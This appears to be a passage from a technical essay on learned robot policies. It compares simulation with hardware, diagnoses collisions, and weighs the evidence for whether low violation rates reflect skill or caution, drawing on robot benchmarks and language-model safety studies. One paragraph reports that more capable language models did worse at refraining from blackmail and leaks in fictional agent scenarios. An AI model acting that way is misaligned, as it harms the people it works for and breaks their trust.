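Here q_real is the joint position recorded on the real robot, and q_sim is the position the simulated robot reaches when given the same actions. The policy doesn't run during the replay, so its sensing and action selection can't affect the difference between q_real and q_sim.

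In the earlier braking example, the car stopped in time in simulation but not on a slick floor. Replaying the real car's commands in simulation would stop the simulated car 10 centimetres short of the obstacle, which would point to the motion step. If the simulated car had hit the obstacle too, the commands would have been unsafe even with the simulator's brakes, and engineers would need to look at sensing, prediction or choice.

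Aljalbout and colleagues compared 13 ways of turning a policy's output into motion on a Franka arm. These are four of their results for reaching a target:

| Policy output | Offline trajectory error | Success, simulation → hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Joint velocities | 0.03 radians | 100% → 100% |
| Joint positions | 0.22 radians | 100% → 6% |
| Changes from the current joint positions | 0.45 radians | 100% → 86% |
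| Joint torques | 0.52 radians | 100% → 64% |

Across all 13, the correlation between offline trajectory error and success on hardware is only about −0.3. One likely reason is that a running policy can observe and correct errors, while errors in a replay go uncorrected. A large offline error therefore shows that the real arm moves differently from the simulated one, but not that this difference caused a particular collision.

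Another possible fault lies in how the real arm handles commands that exceed its motion limits. Every action from the policies that output joint positions broke at least one of these limits. A filter and a rate limiter on the arm alter such commands before they reach the motors. The simulation had no rate limiter, because adding one badly disrupted training. A robot could therefore command a sharp avoiding movement that the limiter softens too much. To detect this, engineers need to log commands before and after the limiter. The limiter is unlikely to explain every failure, though, since one design broke the limits with 99% of its actions in a pushing task and still succeeded 73% of the time on hardware.

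Replay becomes less reliable once the robot touches something. *R2S-Eval* (2026) found that a small error in an object's starting position can change when contact occurs and turn a real success into a simulated failure. Its replay procedure therefore tries slightly different starting positions, up to eight times, and stops when one succeeds. That is reasonable for reproducing a success, but in a diagnosis it could hide a difference between simulated and real physics. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) tests how the robot carries out commands separately from how objects respond. This helps because an arm can follow its commands exactly while a bottle slides farther than expected.

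Even a good replay may not be accurate enough to reconstruct a near miss. In *FactoryBench* (2026), 1,155 real episodes with an industrial arm differed from their simulated replays by about 13 millimetres at the tool. Some of the policies Hao tested passed within 10 millimetres of a pillar, so a 13-millimetre error could determine whether the replay included a collision.

### Reading the robot's danger estimate

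Some robots calculate an explicit estimate of danger, which engineers can record on hardware. *UEREBot* (Xu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that walks to a goal while dodging fast-moving objects. Fifty times a second, its planner predicts where nearby objects will be next and computes a threat score. One policy follows the path, another makes evasive movements, and a third network blends their commands according to the score.

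If a thrown ball hit this robot, the logs could narrow down the cause:

- If the threat score stayed low, sensing or prediction failed. Running the planner again with the ball's true position would help show which.
- If the score rose in time but the robot kept following its path, the fault lies in how it chose its command.
- If it commanded a jump but didn't leave the ground in time, the fault lies in its motion.

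The second result is the closest to lost caution, although the blending network may simply have learned to respond badly to a high score.

Engineers can't check a danger estimate just by counting collisions, because a robot that responds well to danger will rarely collide after a high estimate. Predicted positions are easier to check, because engineers can compare them with where the ball actually went.

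Most VLA models have no explicit danger estimate, so researchers have to look for one in the models' internal signals. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) takes a similar approach to failures of two-handed tool use, applying the same test to individual sensors, a vision-language model's internal signals and its written answers. It finds that the internal signals represent which hand was late. A comparable signal for danger would show that the model had detected the hazard, but the signal might have little effect on the model's movements, like the instructions that Jiang and colleagues studied.

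A policy's uncertainty about its own next action is a possible substitute. *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (2026) tested this on a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. Without a stopping rule, 62.7% of attempts succeeded. A strict rule stopped 87.8% of attempts for high uncertainty, and 91.0% of the rest succeeded. If the rule is applied to the same attempts, about 59% of those it stopped would have succeeded. High uncertainty was therefore weak evidence of failure, although low uncertainty was a good sign of success.

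### Measured causes and likely ones

Published diagnoses often combine measured failures with untested explanations. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) ran seven VLA models on 68 simulated industrial scenarios. None completed any scenario, while a scripted controller completed them all. SmolVLA collided in 66 scenarios and missed its grasp in the other two. The models had moved to a new simulator, not to hardware, but the same kind of fault could occur on a real arm.

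Kim conjectures that SmolVLA's actions were probably on the wrong scale, which made the arm overshoot and caused the measured collisions. The test software used fixed factors, such as 0.02 metres for position, to convert each model's output into movements, so a model trained on another scale could move the arm too far. Rerunning the scenarios with a smaller factor would be a simple check. If Kim is right, the fault is in the connection between the policy and the arm, and making SmolVLA more careful would not fix it.

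A low collision count can reflect short episodes as well as safe movement. A fine-tuned version of GR00T N1.6 missed every grasp but never collided with anything, while the version without fine-tuning collided eight times. Kim regards the fine-tuned model's movements as safer, but its episodes averaged 2.2 seconds, compared with 64.3 for the other version, so it also had much less time to hit anything.

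*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared simulation and hardware more closely. It ran each of five systems with the same weights on a low-cost arm and on a simulated copy of it, using 45 matched layouts. Success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation. The robot succeeded only in simulation in 57 pairs of episodes, and only on hardware in 10.

The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and an episode failed if the bin moved more than half an inch. Hickok concludes that the lighter bin largely explains the low success rates on the bin tasks. There is some direct evidence for this, since one system, which combined a language model with a learned grasping policy, knocked the bin in five of its seven failed episodes with the real bin.

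The bin can't explain the whole gap, though. The published counts can be split by whether the task used it:

| Tasks | Successes in simulation | Successes on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| With the bin | 60 of 90 | 36 of 90 |
| Without the bin | 66 of 135 | 43 of 135 |

Twenty-three of the 47 successes lost on hardware were on tasks with no bin. Hickok also shrank many of the larger objects to 70–90% of their real size in simulation, which may have made them easier to grasp or fit into a space, but the study doesn't measure this effect separately.

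A lighter bin makes the task harder, but failures with it can also reflect a lack of skill. When the task was to put a single object in the bin, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 3 of 9 real episodes and Galaxea 0.5 in 7 of 9, so a better policy could probably have avoided some of GR00T's failures despite the light bin. Adding weight to the real bin and repeating the test would show how many failures its lightness caused.

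Xu and colleagues tested their dodging robot in thousands of simulated episodes and 200 real trials:

| Outcome | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without hitting a fixed obstacle | 80% | 75% |
| Avoided every moving obstacle | 81% | 70% |
| Did both | 74% | 64% |

The paper attributes the losses mainly to delays from the robot's limited onboard computer, noisy or interrupted sensing, and more complex terrain. All three are plausible, but no experiment separates their effects. The tests also differed, since the simulated obstacles were moving balls while the real ones included pedestrians and people poking the robot with sticks. With 200 trials, the five-point drop in reaching the goal could be due to chance, but the larger drop in avoidance is less likely to be.

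In simulation, avoidance fell from 81% to 75% when Xu and colleagues turned off the prediction of obstacle movements, which makes the first two explanations more credible. Poor or late predictions could therefore account for part of the loss on hardware. Adding the real robot's measured delay to the simulator or giving the real robot obstacle positions from motion capture would test this directly.

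### Slowing down in unfamiliar surroundings

Caution is easier to observe when a robot has a known reason to slow down. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) gives an early example, in which a drone and a toy car used camera images to predict whether a planned movement would end in a collision. Several neural networks, each trained on a different sample of the robot's experience, made the prediction. They tended to agree in familiar surroundings and disagree in unfamiliar ones.

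The robot used a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the collision risk:

risk = L(m + λs)

Here m is the networks' average output, s measures their disagreement, λ sets how much the disagreement counts, and L converts the result into a probability. The planner multiplied this risk by the square of the robot's speed to get an expected collision penalty, so it favoured lower speeds when the risk was high. For example, if m is −3 and the networks agree, the risk is about 5%. With the same m, if λ is 1 and s is 2, the risk rises to about 27%. The robot would have to slow from 1 metre per second to about 0.42 to keep the penalty the same.

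To check whether the drone was responding to its surroundings or just moving slowly everywhere, the researchers replaced the disagreement term with a constant in simulation. Small and moderate constants did not improve safety, while a very large one made the drone safer but much slower. Disagreement gave a better balance between safety and speed, which suggests that the drone slowed down selectively.

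The real robots learned on hardware, so these tests didn't involve transfer from simulation. The drone had substantially fewer collisions when it accounted for uncertainty, especially at high speeds, but it took longer to approach its target speed. The car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and reached similar speeds, though with only two training runs per version.

This design also lets engineers separate caution from skill when the robot fails to slow down. The weight λ sets how cautious the robot is, and producing a useful measure of disagreement is a skill. If the real camera shows something unfamiliar and the networks all predict with high confidence that it is safe, the robot will drive fast even though λ hasn't changed. Kahn and colleagues warn that overconfident estimates can lead to catastrophic failures, while overly pessimistic ones leave the robot "perpetually scared".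 Recording m, s and the speed on hardware would help engineers tell a poor estimate from a weak response to a good one.

Later methods that use uncertainty include SPiDR, which penalizes simulator disagreement, and policies that choose their own risk setting. But slowing down by itself is weak evidence of caution. In *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026), a simulated humanoid slows down when its depth cameras detect stairs or a box because it has no fast way to cross them. Hickok's language-model system took a median of 197 seconds per real episode, versus 38 for the grasping policy alone, largely because the arm waited while the model computed its next step.

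Robots that learn by imitation can also learn their speed from the people who demonstrated the task. *FreeSpeed* (2026) changes the speed of such policies without retraining them. On four real tasks, it ran them at 0.38 to 1.97 times their normal speed with almost no change in average success. Engineers could use a similar method to speed up a robot where it normally slows down. If the robot still completed the task but violated more constraints, slowing down had made it safer but wasn't necessary for success.

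## The argument that learned caution is mostly skill

If a robot slows down only where haste would make it fail, its slowness is part of its competence. A sceptic could say the same of most safe behaviour in robots. The argument runs as follows:

1. People call a robot cautious because it violates few constraints.
2. Most violations are errors of perception or control, such as misjudging a distance or losing a grip.
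3. Violations become rarer as robots get better at their tasks, even without safety training.
4. A low violation rate is therefore weak evidence that a robot has a separate disposition to be careful.

The argument allows that some robots really are cautious. π0, for example, learned to refuse most of the hazardous tasks in HazardArena while its success on safe ones stayed the same. But a skilled robot that isn't cautious could have equally few collisions, so an engineer can't tell from the count alone which kind of robot they have. If the argument is right, a policy that starts violating constraints on hardware has usually lost skill, because it had little caution to begin with.

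The third premise is the easiest to test, because benchmarks have scored dozens of policies without safety training that differ widely in skill.

### The same argument about language models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks for language models measure anything beyond general ability. They put the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ability tests onto a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, and used it as a capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite rankings. Higher benchmark scores are safer throughout:

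| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

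About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a company could raise those scores just by building a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such a gain as progress on safety. They also describe the "jangle fallacy", which is assuming that two measures capture different things because they have different names. The sceptic thinks a robot's violation rate and its success rate often both measure skill.

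The Brier score shows how a measure meant to test something else can mostly track skill. It measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth, and researchers use it to test calibration, such as whether a model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. But the score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. Researchers can still use the Brier score to compare two calibration methods on one model, because accuracy then changes little. Similarly, a violation count is more useful for comparing one robot before and after safety training than for comparing two robots of different skill.

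Scores on the ethics benchmark that tested knowledge rose with capability, while scores on those that tested how models tend to behave did not. Ren and colleagues suggest that this distinction may hold more widely but warn against relying on it without measurement. For a robot, the equivalent difference would be between recognising a hot pan and keeping away from it.

The same safety benchmark can seem to measure capability or something else, depending on which score people report. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 language models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one, models judge whether recorded actions were unsafe. Accuracy averaged over unsafe and harmless records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16. Models that scored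 higher on the knowledge test also tended to be better at completing multi-step retail tasks (0.60), but worse at refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

Small sets of models can also mislead. The correlation Wang and colleagues found was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, and it fell to 0.16 when they tested more. Robot studies often compare fewer than nine.

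### Evidence that skill makes robots safer

In ForesightSafety-VLA, Lyu and colleagues added hazards such as heated cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps to simulated tasks, which gave them 66 scenarios. They published full results for four policies:

| Policy | Success | Successes with a violation | Failures with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48% | 12.5% | 28.8% |
| RDT | 40% | 25.0% | 43.3% |
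| Diffusion Policy | 34% | 29.4% | 48.5% |
| ACT | 32% | 37.5% | 54.4% |

The weaker policies' successes were more often unsafe and their failures were more dangerous, so doing less did not make them safer. Lyu and colleagues conclude that safety is part of competence in perception and control, and that engineers can't rely only on a safety filter added afterwards.

ACT violated a constraint in 49% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 21%. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded more often, and successes are safer than failures, but this explains little of the difference. If ACT had matched OpenVLA-OFT's 48% success rate, with the same violation rates among its successes and failures, it would still have violated a constraint in about 46% of attempts. The rest of the difference comes from OpenVLA-OFT moving more safely in both successful and failed attempts. Better perception and control would produce this result,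 but so would greater caution.

The study also offers some support for the second premise. In ten of the scenarios, the team altered the camera images, for example by changing the lighting or blocking part of the view, but not the physical scene. Safety cost rose noticeably before success collapsed. Since the hazards hadn't changed, the extra cost must have come from what the policies saw. Perception errors are the natural explanation, although a careful robot might have slowed down when its view got worse.

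With only four policies, chance alone would rank them in the same order on success and safety one time in 24. Lyu and colleagues also plot results for a wider set of policies, and the pattern looks similar. However, they plot safe success against safety cost, and a violation counts against a policy on both measures, so part of the relation comes from how the measures are defined.

Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024), in *The One RING*, give a reason why task training alone might teach a robot to avoid collisions. RING is a policy that guides robots of many shapes to household objects such as a sofa or a mug. It trained in simulation on a million random robot bodies, first by copying planned routes and then by trial and error. During trial and error, the reward at each step was

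r = progress towards the object + 10 on success − 0.01

A collision in this simulator has almost no effect except to waste the robot's time, and each wasted step carries a penalty of 0.01. Even so, Eftekhar and colleagues report that RING learned to take conservative paths. RING is a real example of a policy whose only incentive to avoid collisions is the delay they cause.

The team then added a penalty of 0.1 for each collision, ten times the cost of a wasted step, and compared the two versions with 2,000 random bodies in 2,000 simulated scenes:

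| | No collision penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| Collision rate | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| Episodes without a collision | 46.9% | 60.6% |

The penalty almost halved the collision rate, and the drop in success is small enough to be due to chance. Training for the task alone had therefore left many collisions that the robot could have avoided with the same cameras and little or no loss of success.

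This result doesn't clearly show that the penalty made the robot more cautious, because the robot still succeeded almost as often. The robot may mostly have learned a skill from the penalty that a loss of 0.01 was too small to teach. That would support the sceptic in one way, because even the effect of safety training can be skill. But it would also weaken the third premise, because the robot had not gained this skill by getting better at the task.

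RING's conservative paths may also have come from the routes it copied. The planner that produced them charged more for passing close to obstacles. Results for a simulated Stretch robot make this explanation more plausible:

| Policy | Training | Success | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoliFormer | Trial and error only | 81% | 45% |
| FLaRe | Shortest-path demonstrations, then trial and error | 82% | 62% |
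| RING | Demonstrations that kept clear of obstacles, then trial and error | 76% | 67% |

RING had the lowest success rate and the most collision-free episodes, so skill at the task can't explain how the policies ranked on avoiding collisions. The demonstrations might, but so might the variety of robot bodies RING trained on. On a simulated Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, RING succeeded at finding things in 72% of episodes and a PoliFormer policy trained for that robot in 55%, but both avoided collisions in about 49%.

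### Kitchen tasks where better robots were no safer

Fan and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the third premise. In SafeVLA-Bench, they ran five policies on 18 kinds of kitchen task from the same starting conditions, with 900 attempts each. The last two columns follow from their published rates:

| Policy | Success | Attempts with no violation | Successes with a violation | Failures with a violation |
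|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 46% | 49% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 53.6% | 51.0% | 46% | 53% |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 51.2% | 47% | 51% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 48.9% | 46% | 63% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 46% | 67% |

The best policy succeeded almost twice as often as the weakest but was no safer. Successes were nearly as likely as failures to include a violation, so turning a failure into a success did little for safety. The best policy's failures were also more dangerous, perhaps because a strong policy fails mainly on tasks where hard contact is likely.

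One possible explanation, from Fan and colleagues, is that nothing in training or testing penalises an unsafe path to the goal. Training teaches these policies to match demonstrated actions or reach an end state, and the benchmark's test of success usually leaves out how hard the robot pressed, how far it tilted a cup and what else it moved.

A better robot also has more opportunities to violate some constraints. For example, it lifts more objects, so it can tilt more of them. GigaWorld tilted a held object too far in 12.9% of attempts and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in 17.7%. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) corrects for these extra opportunities by dividing the number of times a robot violated each constraint by the number of times it applied. If a robot grasps ten objects and two of them slip, its rate for unstable grasps is 0.2, however many tasks it completes. Across seven policies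 on kitchen and tabletop tasks, higher success still didn't necessarily mean safer execution, so extra opportunities don't seem to be the whole explanation.

Some tasks may be impossible to complete without violating a constraint, in which case more skill wouldn't help. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every success by every policy violated a constraint. In 15 of 58 kitchen and tabletop tasks, even the policy with the lowest violation rate violated a constraint in at least 20% of its successes.

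The safety results also depend on where the force limit is set. Raising it from 200 to 500 newtons would increase the average safe share in the kitchen from 49% to 77%. Simulated peak forces are partly artefacts of the physics engine, and many exceed the limit for only a fraction of a second. If the 200-newton limit mostly catches harmless contact, real differences in safety between policies could be hard to see. Comparing success and safety again under the higher limit would be worthwhile.

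### Why the pooled figures mislead

SafeVLA-Bench also reports a result that seems to favour the sceptic. Across 76 combinations of policy and task suite, success and safety had a Kendall correlation of 0.53. This is the share of pairs in which the combination with higher success also has higher safety, minus the share in which it has lower safety. Ignoring ties, about 76% of pairs agree and 24% disagree.

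But 78% of those pairs compare results from different suites. The kitchen suite is harder to complete and harder to complete safely, with an average success rate of 45% and an average safe share of 47%. Average success on the four tabletop suites is between 84% and 97%. A kitchen result will therefore usually have lower success and lower safety than a tabletop result, even if the two policies are equally good. Within a single suite, the correlation falls to 0.34, so the more successful of two policies is the safer one about two times in three. This supports the third premise, but only modestly, and the relation was statistically significant in only two of the five suites. These correlations leave out the five kitchen policies in the table above.

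The comparison between failures and successes has the same problem. Overall, 58% of failures and 22% of successes violated a constraint. That looks like strong evidence that incompetence causes violations, but most of the failures came from the kitchen. Working from the published averages for the same policies, the figures separate like this:

| | Successes with a violation | Failures with a violation |
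|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks | 19% | 56% |
| Kitchen tasks | 46% | 58% |

On the tabletop, a failed attempt was about three times as likely as a successful one to include a violation, but in the kitchen the difference was much smaller. Even the tabletop figures don't show that clumsiness causes violations, because a collision can itself make an attempt fail. Failed attempts also usually run until time is up, which gives the robot longer to hit something.

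### Preferring the safer of two successes

Fan and colleagues also tested whether they could make a skilled policy, π0.5, safer. It succeeded in 99.5% of test attempts on one tabletop suite but avoided violations in only 85.0%. To collect training data, they ran it eight times from each of 200 starting positions. It succeeded in 1,577 of the 1,600 runs, but 202 of those successes violated a constraint, almost always because the robot moved a nearby object more than 5 millimetres. For 170 of the 202, the policy also succeeded without a violation at least once from the same starting position.

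The team made 607 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe success from the same start. Because both members of each pair succeeded, a success label could not have distinguished them. The team then used direct preference optimization, which trains a policy to shift towards the preferred member of each pair and away from the other.

Over three training runs, the average safe share rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Unsafe successes fell from 14.5% of attempts to 8.2%. The safe share rose in all three runs, to 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%, though the smallest gain was only seven attempts in 200.

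The policy needed to learn which successes were unsafe, and comparing pairs seems to have taught it this better than copying safe ones. Fine-tuning the same policy on randomly chosen successes gave a safe share of 84.0%, so further practice was not the reason for the improvement. Fine-tuning it on only safe successes gave 86.0%.

This counts against the third premise, because the policy already succeeded 99.5% of the time and had almost nothing left to learn from task training. It counts less clearly against the second. A policy that sometimes succeeds safely from a given position may still lack skill rather than motive, just as a darts player who sometimes hits the bullseye can miss from the same spot by mistake. Preference training may have made π0.5 more precise around other objects. Its success rate fell little, so the result is not clear evidence of caution either.

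### What a violation does to the task

A distinction that none of these studies proposes might reconcile their results. It concerns how the hazard is related to the task:

| Relation | Example | Effect of a violation on the task | Expected effect of more skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard obstructs the task | A wall on the way to the goal | Makes success slower or less likely | Fewer violations |
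| The hazard lies beside the task | A bottle leaning on the can that the robot must move | Little or none | Little change |
| The task is the hazard | Pushing a metal utensil into a socket | Comes with success | More violations |

In SafeStage, Luo and colleagues show that a robot can let a bottle fall and still pass the success check, because the can it is moving reaches the plate. Task reward gives a robot a reason to avoid hitting a wall, but not to keep the bottle from falling.

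The tabletop results of Fan and colleagues allow a rough test, because they report each kind of violation separately. Three of the 18 policies had average success rates between 69% and 87%, and the other fifteen were above 90%. Averaging the published violation rates in each group gives:

| Violation | Three weaker policies | Fifteen stronger policies |
|---|---|---|
| The arm touches itself | 7.8% | 0.8% |
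| Contact force reaches 200 newtons | 15.4% | 11.6% |
| A nearby object moves 5 millimetres or more | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| A held object tilts 15 degrees or more (longest tasks only) | 5.3% | 7.0% |

An arm pressed against itself can't move freely, so this hazard obstructs the task, and it almost disappeared among the stronger policies. Nudging a neighbouring object rarely affects success, and it was equally common among weak and strong policies. Both results fit the distinction between hazards that obstruct the task and hazards that don't. However, there were only three weak policies, and it would be easy to sort the hazards to suit the results. Someone else might explain self-contact as ordinary clumsiness, without a theory about obstruction.

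The kitchen results and the preference training also fit. Most kitchen violations involved excessive force or tilt, which the success check usually ignores, and π0.5 needed safety labels to stop disturbing its surroundings. The clearest evidence for the third relation comes from HazardArena, where hazardous completions rose as the models became more skilled. The kitchen task in which every success was unsafe also supports it, because any policy that gets better at that task will violate the constraint more often. The language-model results of Ren and colleagues look similar, since WMDP treats as dangerous the same knowledge that makes a model capable in biology.

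The results in ForesightSafety-VLA fit this prediction less well. Doing steps in the wrong order, such as inserting an object before opening the container, should usually obstruct the task. Moving close to a heat source usually doesn't. In one attempt that Lyu and colleagues examine, the robot spent about 40% of the time in the warning zone around a heat source and still lifted the pot. Skill should therefore have helped more with ordering than with heat. Yet ACT's safety cost was about twice that of OpenVLA-OFT for both (0.29 against 0.14 for ordering, and 0.54 against 0.26 for heat), and the ratio was between 2.1 and 2.4 in all five hazard categories. A steadier arm may stay out of danger zones even when avoiding them doesn't help with the task. "Little change" is therefore too strong as a general prediction.

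RING only partly fits this argument. Collisions delay it, and it learned to avoid many of them, but the 0.01 penalty for each wasted step left many others for a stronger penalty to remove. So it matters how much a hazard obstructs the task, as well as whether it does. The comparisons on the Stretch and the A1 fit the argument less well, because collisions delayed every policy, yet the more successful policies were no safer.

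The sceptic's conclusion looks strongest for hazards that obstruct the task, because skill alone can explain a low violation rate there. Skill is a poorer explanation for hazards beside the task, but caution isn't necessarily a better one. On the suite used for the preference training, VLA-Adapter and the original π0.5 both succeeded in 99.0% of the main benchmark's attempts, but VLA-Adapter moved a nearby object too far in 7.5% of attempts and π0.5 in 23.5%. Neither was trained to avoid disturbing other objects, and VLA-Adapter disturbed fewer without succeeding less often. Its better record may come from its design or from the demonstrations it copied, as RING's may have. A robot can therefore have safe habits that reflect neither skill at its task nor a willingness to sacrifice anything for safety.

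### Little of this evidence comes from hardware

Nearly all of these results come from simulation. RING ran on several real robots, but Eftekhar and colleagues measured its collisions in simulation. ForesightSafety-VLA and SafeManip are entirely simulated.

Fan and colleagues ran a small hardware test in which SmolVLA controlled a low-cost arm that had to put four grocery items in a box. It succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts, though in four of those the item slipped or fell before the intended release and still ended up in the box. The robot disturbed another object in four of its 14 failures but only one of its 26 successes. Violations were thus more common in failed attempts on hardware too, even though the hazard was separate from the task. One of the researchers labelled each attempt from video. The test included only one policy, so it can't show whether a more skilled one would have been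 safer.

A hazard that obstructs the task in simulation also may no longer obstruct it on hardware. For example, a simulated wall stops the robot, but a real cardboard box slides away when the robot hits it. More skill would then do less to prevent violations.
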